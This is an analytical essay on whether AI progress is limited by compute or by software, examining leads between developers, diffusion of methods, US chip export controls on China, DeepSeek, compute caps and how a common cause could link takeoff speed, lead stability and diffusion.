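Hanson looks right about sharing. A language model's answers are ordinary text, so a developer can train almost any other language model on them, even one of a different size and design. Lags of a few months also fit his view better than Yudkowsky's. But the biggest innovations have come from fewer places than Hanson's view might suggest. Epoch AI points out that Google and OpenAI, both of which had a lot of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Yudkowsky was also mainly describing what would happen once AI could improve itself, and the record so far hardly tests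 that.

Some software advances also spread less easily. A method that works best in huge training runs helps a follower less if they can't afford one, even if they know every detail of the method. Large training runs also take practical skill, such as keeping thousands of chips working together, which can't be fully learned from a paper. Fogelson and colleagues mention improvements that suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and surrounding software. Mertens and colleagues found that about half of the software gains among small models came from methods that only some developers had.

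Automated research could close several of the channels through which capabilities now spread. If AI makes most of the discoveries, a company can manage with fewer human researchers, and each one who leaves may know a smaller share of those discoveries. If the company also keeps its newest models private, rivals cannot distil the models' answers or imitate the product.

Theft of weights would remain possible, and it would become more valuable because the thief would gain an automated researcher, which it could use to start catching up. The stolen model would still fall behind quickly. At 5 OOMs of software progress a year, it would be 1.25 OOMs behind after three months. How easily software advances spread to followers would then depend heavily on the leader's computer security.

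### Running a copied model

A follower who has the weights still needs chips to run the model, but a few are enough for some purposes. At the prices in AISI's report, one long attempt to break into a simulated network with GLM-5.2 costs an estimated $46, so $1 million would pay for almost 22,000 attempts. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to create working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less before.

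Running a whole workforce takes far more hardware. The training cluster in the earlier example could run about 1.2 million copies of a human-level AI. A follower who stole that AI but had only a thousandth of the chips could run 1,200 copies. Each copy would be as capable as the leader's, but the leader would have a thousand times as many to work on the next model.

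## What export controls and compute limits can hold

Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep Chinese AI developers short of advanced chips, but the controls do little to stop papers, methods or published weights from reaching China. If leads depend on chip holdings, Chinese models should have stayed well behind. This test is messy because the rules keep changing, smugglers evade them, and China now rejects some of the chips that the United States would let it buy.

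### The rules to November 2026

The earliest restrictions covered chipmaking machines and individual companies such as Huawei, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department extended them to all chips above a certain performance, and a year later it tightened the limits. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made the H20, a weaker chip for China that met the new rules. Commerce required a licence for the H20 too in April 2025 but relented in July. China then restricted imports of the chip.

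President Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed sales of the H200, which computes as fast as Nvidia's 2022 H100 but has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January. Officials now judge each application separately instead of presuming refusal. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers get, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

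Few H200s have reached mainland China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August 2026, and that most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that several large Chinese companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing has also told data-centre projects that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

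Before a rule of 16 November, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Commerce had long advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the seller ships nothing to the user, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies with Chinese parents more than a set amount of computing power. Existing providers have 90 days to get licences. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, calculates the threshold as about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but doubts that Commerce will enforce it.

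### Smuggled and home-made chips

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and press investigations say left legitimate channels, then allowed for cases nobody had detected. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by how much each seems to sell. The first method gave about 530,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and the second about 700,000. (An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one.)

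The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling is noticed, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10% to 80%. Trade records give some independent support. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

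China's own chip production adds little computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia, but with less than 4% of the computing power (880,000 H100 equivalents against 23 million). The immediate limit is high-bandwidth memory. About 510,000 of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

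The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong therefore matter despite their age. They equal about two thirds of Huawei's output for the year. In a case for keeping the controls, the Council on Foreign Relations argues that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### Each country's share

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from about 5% to 15%, largely because they count different things.

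| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that ended up in the country | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Chips that the country's companies own | End of 2025 | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Large clusters located in the country | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

The first row, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and includes chips that China makes itself. The second, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), uses company accounts and analysts' estimates to divide known chip sales among buyers, and leaves out smuggled and rented chips. The third, also by Epoch AI, comes from a collection of public data on clusters. The accompanying paper, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers more than 500 of them. A cluster located in one country may have users in another.

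Much of the difference between the first two rows disappears once the missing chips are added. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's compute, which would raise China's share from 5% to 8%. ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute makes up another fifth of China's supply, which brings the total to around 10%. A US-to-China ratio of about 7 to 1 is therefore a reasonable central figure, and it seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, cites Epoch AI's finding that the United States received 60–63% of new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

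Counting chips instead of computing power would make China look stronger, since it received 18% of the chips. Measured by the electricity its chips use, its share is around 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, about twice its share of computing power in the same ownership data. Even computing power overstates how capable Chinese hardware is, because it ignores memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software that runs them.

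### Sixteen times the compute and half a year

National compute totals are a poor guide to training compute because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute goes to other uses and other companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the American advantage in training compute is about 16-fold. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that IFP used Epoch AI's capability index to calculate that this advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead was about 6.5 months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

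Other comparisons make the gap look smaller still. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points on Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, and the best Chinese model had 1,464. Stanford's AI Index reports this as a gap of 2.7%, but the percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. If the points work like chess ratings, a 39-point advantage means people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Many questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so these votes don't measure how far apart the models are on hard tasks.

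The simple gap formula gives nearly the same result as IFP's prediction. If compute grows fivefold a year and software threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a 16-fold advantage equals about a year of growth. The table uses fivefold annual compute growth throughout.

| Software growth | Leak time | Lead from 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 4 months | 14 months |
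| 3-fold a year | None | 12 months |
| 10-fold a year | None | 8.5 months |
| 33-fold a year | None | 6.5 months |

It is therefore unsurprising that a country with many times the compute leads by only months, but harder to explain why the lead is half a year instead of a whole one. Fast leaks can't fully explain it, because with software improving threefold a year, even a follower who learned every method at once would be 12 months behind. To be only six months behind, the follower would have to get more out of each chip than the leader does.

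Distillation can do that. At the slower rate, a 6.5-month lead corresponds to a 4.3-fold gap in effective compute, so distillation would have to cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7, or 5.3 if methods also take four months to leak. Both figures fit Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces compute needs several-fold.

But the numbers have possible explanations other than distillation. Software growing 33-fold a year would produce the same lead without it, and that rate is within the range MIRI found for catch-up progress. Public tests may also understate the gap between Chinese models and the leaders. If they do so by almost a factor of two, as they did for open models in the comparison of public and private tests, the real lead is about a year and there is no discrepancy to explain. A smaller compute ratio would also shorten the lead the formula predicts, to under nine months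 with the national ratio of 7.

The record is also too noisy to show the effect of a change in the rules. Doubling the American advantage in training compute should lengthen the lead by about three months, but different ways of measuring the lead give results almost that far apart.

### Training, experiments and users

A shortage of chips doesn't affect all uses equally. According to Hudson Institute testimony in favour of the controls, compute lets a developer train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. Tests of the best model measure training directly, experiments only after a delay, and deployment hardly at all.

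China depends most on foreign hardware for frontier training, which takes many thousands of chips working together. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters are a fifth of China's supply but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for six leading models. The developers could only have rented or smuggled those chips. By contrast, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

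ChinaTalk says that cutting off rented compute would add six months to the United States' lead. That is about right for compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* says worldwide sales of AI computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If its supply grew at that rate, China would need about five months to recover from losing a third of its best hardware. But software would keep improving, so by the gap formula the same loss would put Chinese models less than two months further behind.

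A shortage of compute for experiments is harder to see. A Chinese developer that puts most of its compute into final training runs has to rely on other companies' results instead of running its own tests. This approach can keep it about half a year behind the leaders, but it is poorly suited to overtaking them.

Serving users takes many chips but can be done with worse ones. A model first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the reply one token at a time, which requires fast memory. Huawei designed one version of its latest chip for the reading stage, so that it could use slower memory there and save scarce fast memory for other chips. Providers can also adapt to worse chips by processing many users' requests together and by running the two stages on separate machines, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

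Export controls may hurt China most by leaving its companies short of chips to run their models. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and a different market must explain part of that gap, but a company that lacks the chips to serve more customers also loses revenue it could spend on more chips. If AI agents later do much of the research, the same shortage would limit how many of them a Chinese developer could run.

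### DeepSeek

The best-known evidence against the controls comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December 2024 it published V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to satisfy the 2022 rules. The training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

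DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of the official training run at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many people took this for the cost of developing the model, but the report says that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek made it by training V3's base model to reason through trial and error, and a later paper in *Nature* put the extra cost at only $294,000. OpenAI had released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. DeepSeek was therefore about four months behind the preview and less than seven weeks behind the full version, even though OpenAI had kept its method secret and hidden most of the model's reasoning from users. A week after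 R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors questioned whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued the opposite that month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought V3 cost roughly what the trend predicted. The cost of training a model of a given ability had been falling about fourfold a year, and V3 was still somewhat worse than American models from the year before, by about a factor of two in compute. It would therefore be normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as those models. He put the cost of his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars.

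He explained R1 by its timing. Training models to reason was new, and everyone had spent little on it so far, so many companies could afford to reach the front. He expected the developers with the most chips to pull away once developers were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on it. He seems right that a compute advantage generally matters least just after someone finds a new method, because the first large gains take little compute.

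Amodei also cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If so, V3's final run used about 4% of them, and DeepSeek had many more for the research that made the run so efficient. The case would then be weak evidence of what a developer could do with only 2,048 chips. It is even weaker evidence about the later controls, because DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until late 2023.

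DeepSeek's next full generation, V4, didn't arrive until 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to power some training. A developer can train a model on one company's chips and serve it on another's, so V4 running well on Huawei hardware would not show that it was trained without Nvidia chips.

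### Whether scarcity defeats itself

Amodei concluded that efficiency makes chips more valuable. If each chip yields more intelligence, and people will pay a lot for more intelligence, companies will buy more chips. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many chips.

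Others think the controls are self-defeating because each new restriction leads China to develop alternatives. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, describes how scarcity pushed Chinese developers towards compute-saving methods, models that anyone can run, and domestically made chips.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but his economic argument has held up well. Spending on data centres didn't fall after R1. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, compared with about $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

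The efficiency argument is also incomplete, because DeepSeek published V3 and R1 with descriptions of its methods, so American companies could use those methods on many more chips. Even if DeepSeek had kept them secret, catching up through efficiency alone would take a long time. If scarcity made Chinese software improve fivefold a year while American software improved threefold, and neither side learned from the other, China would need more than five years to make up for a 16-fold disadvantage in compute.

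Chips made in China could weaken the controls more permanently, though slowly. The rules guarantee Huawei customers it might not otherwise have had, but according to Epoch AI, its chips are likely to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's up to 2030 or beyond. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who supports the restrictions, attributed the small number of H200 orders to China's wish to build its own industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If that is why Beijing is turning away better chips, it is accepting a larger gap now in the hope of narrowing it later.

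Amodei's forecasts have held up less well than his economic reasoning. China did get millions of chips. IFP estimates that it has access to 4.6 million H100 equivalents, including rented and smuggled ones, and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The American lead hasn't clearly grown either. Amodei put DeepSeek's V3 level with American models seven to ten months older, and IFP put the gap at 6.5 months in 2026.

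### Limits on training compute

Export controls mainly affect the ratio between two countries' compute, and a better method doesn't change that ratio if both countries learn it. A rule that sets a fixed amount of compute gets weaker with every improvement in methods, because the same amount can then do more.

A Chinese company can rent 760 H100s without triggering the licence requirement. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, those chips could repeat V3's training in about five months. If training became three times as efficient over a year, the same chips could then produce an equally good model in seven weeks. If it became 16 times as efficient, they could do so in ten days.

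A cap on training runs has the same weakness. If no one were allowed to use more than, say, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a model, developers could still raise effective compute by improving their methods, so the cap's effect would depend heavily on how fast those methods improve.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Time until the cap allows ten times the effective compute |
|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 2.1 years |
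| 16-fold a year | 10 months |
| 60-fold a year | Under 7 months |

The two faster rates are MIRI's median and average for catch-up progress. They are a fair guide to how soon a small developer could reproduce today's best models under a cap, but they give too early a date for when anyone could surpass those models.

A worldwide cap on the size of training runs might also slow software progress, because methods that help mainly in larger runs would stop yielding new gains. Developers could look for methods that suit runs of the permitted size. They could also move compute to uses the cap doesn't cover, such as running a model for much longer on each answer.

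Regulators could offset threefold annual progress by cutting the cap threefold every year, but not for long. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 290 H100s for 100 days, if each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. After five years, the cap would have fallen from 10<sup>24</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in four months. Inspectors who can find a data centre have little chance of finding one chip.

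### Restricting research

Some proposals cover research as well as hardware. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, put smaller ones under supervision and require owners to register any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, or that makes it easier to train models on scattered or ordinary computers.

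The cap alone would leave little margin, as V3 shows. Training it in 2024 took 3.3 times the permitted compute. When the draft came out 11 months later, matching V3 would have taken about 1.2 times the limit if software progress were threefold a year, and about a quarter of the limit if it were 16-fold. But if the research rules slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the effective compute possible under the cap would take almost six years to grow tenfold, instead of about two.

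A cap that binds every leading developer also shifts competition from compute to methods. Once they all train at the limit, the compute term in the gap formula is zero, and the developer with the best methods leads. This makes a compute-bound world software-bound, so a single clever idea matters more than before. Unless the agreement also limited research, it would give developers more reason to improve their methods, which is the work most likely to undermine it.

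Limits on software research would be harder to enforce than limits on chips. Chips come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity, while many past software innovations took almost no compute to find, and someone can work on the next one with a laptop. Governments would have to watch researchers, journals and software, and decide which work to restrict. Much of that work would also have harmless uses, since a method that makes dangerous models cheaper to train usually does the same for medical ones. The rules might still work reasonably well without catching everyone, because most progress comes from large, well-funded teams that publish or sell what they make and would be hard to hide.

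### Secrecy about algorithms

Keeping methods secret is less drastic than stopping research, and it would do more to strengthen export controls than to strengthen compute caps. If a leading country delayed leaks from four months to twelve, its software advantage would grow by eight months of progress. If software improves threefold a year, those eight months are worth 0.32 OOM, about the same as doubling the country's advantage in chips, and would lengthen its lead by about three months. If software improves by 5 OOMs a year, they are worth 3.3 OOMs, which no plausible chip policy could match. Export controls are therefore more effective than secrecy while software improves slowly, but this would reverse if AI started to speed up AI research.

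To maintain such secrecy, a company would have to secure its computers and also keep its best models off the market, so that rivals couldn't distill them or imitate its products. It would then give up the revenue that pays for its chips.

Under a compute cap, secrecy could keep efficient methods away from people who train models illegally, but it would also make the cap harder to administer. An inspector needs to know how efficient a developer's methods are to judge whether a run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is dangerous, and a developer with valuable methods has a strong incentive not to disclose them.

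## Whether one cause explains speed, lead and diffusion

A secrecy rule can lengthen a lead without changing how fast AI improves, so the limit on progress can't be the only thing that matters. It could still be the main reason some combinations of speed, lead and diffusion are more likely than others. Philosophers have worked out fairly precisely what that would mean.

### What a common cause is

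The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two events occur together more often than by chance, and neither causes the other, then some earlier event causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains this with his example of a travelling theatre company whose two leading actors usually eat together. Their restaurant serves tainted food on 10% of nights. On those nights each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill, compared with 10% on other nights.

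Each actor is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The food explains all of the excess. If you know whether the food was tainted, hearing that one actor is ill tells you nothing more about whether the other is. In Reichenbach's terms, the food *screens off* one illness from the other.

The limit on AI progress could work in the same way. As an invented example, suppose AI is equally likely to be software-bound or compute-bound. A fast takeoff has a probability of 0.8 in a software-bound world and 0.2 in a compute-bound one. A volatile lead, meaning one that often changes hands, has a probability of 0.7 in a software-bound world and 0.2 in a compute-bound one. The probability of both together is

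0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.30

The overall probability of a fast takeoff is 0.5, and that of a volatile lead is 0.45. If speed and lead were independent, the probability of both would be only 0.225.

| Combination | Actual probability | If speed and lead were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, volatile lead | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| Slow takeoff, stable lead | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| Fast takeoff, stable lead | 0.20 | 0.275 |
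| Slow takeoff, volatile lead | 0.15 | 0.225 |

Scenario planners often put two uncertainties on the axes of a table and write a story for each cell. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists the speed of takeoff and the concentration of power among AI systems as separate factors. Listing them separately is a reasonable way to explain them, but Serious Insights' *Scenario planning how to test scenarios* warns that two uncertainties from different fields can be proxies for each other, which leaves several cells with much the same story.

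In the invented example, a planner who assumed independence would overestimate the probability of a fast takeoff with a stable lead by more than a third. In that combination, one developer might pull ahead permanently. The error grows with each outcome added. If wide diffusion has a probability of 0.7 in a software-bound world and 0.3 in a compute-bound one, all three software-bound outcomes occur together with a probability of 0.20, compared with 0.11 under independence.

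### How strong the correlation is

The excess probability of two outcomes occurring together has a simple formula:

excess = *p* × (1 − *p*) × *a* × *b*

Here *p* is the probability that AI is software-bound, and *a* and *b* are how much more likely each outcome is in a software-bound world than in a compute-bound one. In the example, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.075, the difference between 0.30 and 0.225. Because the formula multiplies *a* by *b*, the correlation is weak if either is small. If a volatile lead were only 0.1 more likely in a software-bound world, the difference would fall to 0.015.

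The excess also depends on how unsure the forecaster is. At 90% confidence that AI is software-bound, the excess falls to 0.027, and at 100% it disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* notes that a common cause produces a correlation only if there is some chance that it is absent. A forecaster who is certain which input limits progress can therefore treat the axes of a scenario table as independent, provided nothing else connects them.

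There will probably be only one takeoff, so nobody can measure the correlation between speed, lead and diffusion across a sample of them. Recent trends are a poor substitute, because any two things that change steadily over the same years will appear correlated. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, and nobody thinks they share a cause (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this example from the philosopher Elliott Sober). Since GPT-4, AI progress has sped up, the best model has lost its place sooner, and open models have followed more closely. This looks like the software-bound pattern, but the three trends could have separate causes.

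### How the outcomes affect one another

Reichenbach's principle applies when neither outcome causes the other, but speed does affect the lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. The further behind it is, the more it can learn. If the leader advances at a steady speed, the gap in capability settles at

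gap = (leader's speed − speed of follower's own research) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning. Suppose the leader gains 10 points of capability a month, the follower's own research adds 2, and δ is 0.1. The gap is 80 points, or eight months of progress. If both do research ten times as fast but δ stays the same, the gap grows to 800 points and the lead is still eight months. If δ also rises tenfold, the gap stays at 80 points and the lead shrinks to just over three weeks. As in the earlier gap formula, the effect of speed depends on how quickly the follower learns.

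The lead also affects speed, because a developer that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that the leader could delay for about a year without losing its place. Such a delay can be longer than the lead. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less and less left to learn from the leader. The model fits those two numbers, which are also judgements by the AI Futures Project, only if the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. A developer whose rival is three weeks behind can wait for much less time. Close competition could therefore speed up takeoff whether progress is compute-bound or software-bound.

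A leader can also change the limit by using its lead to raise money for chips. Greenblatt and Mallen point out that the chipmaker TSMC has revenue of only about $100 billion a year, and that AI took about 15% of its most advanced production when they wrote. A leader with enough money could therefore outbid phone makers for the rest. If all of that production went to AI, AI chip output would rise almost sevenfold without a new factory.

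A shortage of chips may in turn push followers towards better software, as Hugging Face said of China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the same argument and cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But the study covers chip companies, and their higher spending doesn't prove that AI developers found better algorithms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the controls could speed up algorithmic progress as a side effect, but that this still needs research.

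Governments and companies can also change diffusion directly. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a US rule in January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The government later rescinded the rule but kept the legal authority behind it. A later letter required a licence to transfer Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. These decisions changed how far a capability could legally spread, but not whether chips or ideas limited progress.

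### What remains once the limit is known

The causes are therefore more complicated than in the theatre example. The limit influences speed, lead and diffusion. Speed changes the lead, close competition encourages speed, and a large lead brings in money for chips that can loosen the limit. Secrecy and open publication also affect the lead and diffusion, whether compute or software is the limit. Some of these effects form loops, which standard causal diagrams don't allow, so a diagram would have to show each step at its own date, with this year's lead affecting next year's chips.

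If the limit were the only connection between takeoff speed and the volatility of the lead, knowing the limit would remove their correlation. Because speed also affects the lead, some correlation will remain, and it may even have the opposite sign. Suppose the compute-bound world is unchanged, but in a software-bound world a fast takeoff puts the leader so far ahead that rivals find it harder to pass. The probability of a volatile lead in the software-bound world is then 0.65 if takeoff is fast and 0.90 if it is slow, which still averages 0.70.

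Fast takeoff and a volatile lead now occur together with a probability of 0.28, still well above 0.225. Seeing a fast takeoff should therefore make a volatile lead seem more likely to someone who doesn't know the limit, but less likely to someone who knows that AI is software-bound. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

Dividing all worlds into two kinds also leaves some correlation between speed and lead, because software-bound worlds could range from mild to extreme. If half of them have a 0.6 chance of a fast takeoff and a 0.5 chance of a volatile lead, and the other half have chances of 1.0 and 0.9, the averages are again 0.8 and 0.7. But the two outcomes occur together in 60% of software-bound worlds, compared with 56% if they were independent. Speed and lead are therefore still correlated among software-bound worlds, even though the limit is their only cause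 in this example.

If a government took over its country's leading AI companies and kept their methods secret, that one change would probably make the lead more stable and diffusion narrower, whether compute or software limited progress. A forecaster would therefore need to know about the takeover as well as the limiting input.

Lead and diffusion are also partly the same thing. If rivals learn every new method within weeks, software leads are short and diffusion between those companies is fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such cases to a dartboard with two overlapping regions, where a dart that lands in one often lands in the other, but only because they share space. We should be careful not to count a short lead and fast copying by the same rivals as two separate pieces of evidence. Diffusion to universities or small companies is more clearly a separate outcome.

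### Cases that break the pattern

Progress limited by compute can still speed up suddenly if most chips are serving customers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a developer divides its compute between serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, so a developer that raised the research share from 10% to 90% would triple its pace almost at once. If it also used nine times as much compute for its training runs, it would gain 0.95 OOM, equivalent to 16 months of compute growth at fivefold a year. But it could do this only once, and it would lose most of its customers.

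Steady growth can also be fast, as in Davidson's compute-centric forecast, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares to the face of Mount Everest. But growth in compute isn't the only cause of the speed in such models. In the scenario used by *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, research speeds up 28-fold during takeoff. Growth in compute contributes a factor of about 2.8, and better AI contributes a factor of ten by making research more productive.

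Software-bound progress could still be slow if it depends on more than one rare insight. The insight that produces human-level AI could set off a burst of progress that stalls until someone has another, and extra copies of the AI might not find it much sooner.

Progress could also slow if chip supplies stop growing and developers can improve only their methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* warns that this might significantly slow the frontier. In its data, the compute used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5. That is 3.7 orders of magnitude against 0.9, so these algorithmic gains alone would have moved the frontier about a fifth as far. More chips would still have helped, so this isn't a purely software-bound case.

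**Software-bound with a durable lead.** A leader can keep its advantage if its methods don't leak. In the discussion below *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo still expected leaks to speed up less than research, which favours the leader, but he was no longer sure that this would outweigh the tendency of leads to get shorter. Greenblatt and Mallen note that if secrecy or regulation made other developers uncompetitive, the leader could move more slowly without losing its lead. A software-bound world could then have a slow takeoff and a stable lead, which is the combination expected in compute-bound worlds according to the claim.

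Capabilities can spread widely even when progress at the frontier is compute-bound. The same data that show compute driving the frontier also show that, among all developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell almost 8,000-fold in about two years. A company can also publish the weights of a model that only it could afford to train.

A claim about tendencies allows for such cases. In the invented example, 35% of worlds combine a fast takeoff with a stable lead or a slow takeoff with a volatile lead. These exceptions would refute the correlation only if they made up about 50% of worlds, the share expected if takeoff speed and lead stability were independent.

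### When the limit changes midway

In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, a software burst of about 3 orders of magnitude stalls and chips matter again. The limit on progress therefore changes partway through, and the leader can be different before and after the change.

Suppose one developer has the best methods and its rival has three times as many chips. During a six-month burst, the first developer's software improves by 3 OOMs, and each improvement leaks to the rival after four months. When the burst ends, the first developer is 2 OOMs ahead in software and 0.48 behind in compute, so it leads by about 1.5 overall. It makes no more discoveries, but its earlier ones keep leaking. After three months the rival has caught up, and a month later it leads by its full compute advantage of 0.48 OOMs.

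The first developer can prevent this by tripling its own stock of chips while it is ahead. If it succeeds, its stable lead in the second period comes from a discovery made in the first, and an observer who looked only at chip holdings would miss that.

The speed of such a takeoff depends on the end point chosen. If getting far beyond human ability takes three orders of magnitude of progress, takeoff lasts six months. If it takes four, and the last has to come from compute growing fivefold a year, takeoff lasts almost two years. Forethought says there has been little strategic thinking about futures in which strongly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion.

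Governments could also change the limit by agreeing to pause. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving AI but keep adding chips, which double every six months. The capability gap between them stays the same, but if the follower secretly resumed work, the time it needed to reach the leader's frozen level would fall from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

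### What the claim can and cannot forecast

If the links hold, a forecaster who becomes more confident that AI is software-bound should raise the probabilities of fast takeoff, volatile leads and wide diffusion. While it is uncertain whether compute or software limits progress, evidence about one outcome should also change expectations of the others. In the original example, seeing a volatile lead raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 0.50 to 0.67. If we already know that AI is software-bound, the probability is 0.80 whether or not the lead is volatile. Today's volatile leads justify a smaller change than in the example, because they also reflect similar chip holdings and staggered release dates, and because the limit could change before takeoff begins.

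Even if the claim is true, changing one outcome may not change the others. Falling air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and brings storms, but breaking the barometer doesn't prevent the storm. If a government banned open-weight models in a software-bound world, it might reduce diffusion without slowing takeoff. A forecaster who saw the narrow diffusion but didn't know about the ban could wrongly conclude that AI progress was compute-bound.

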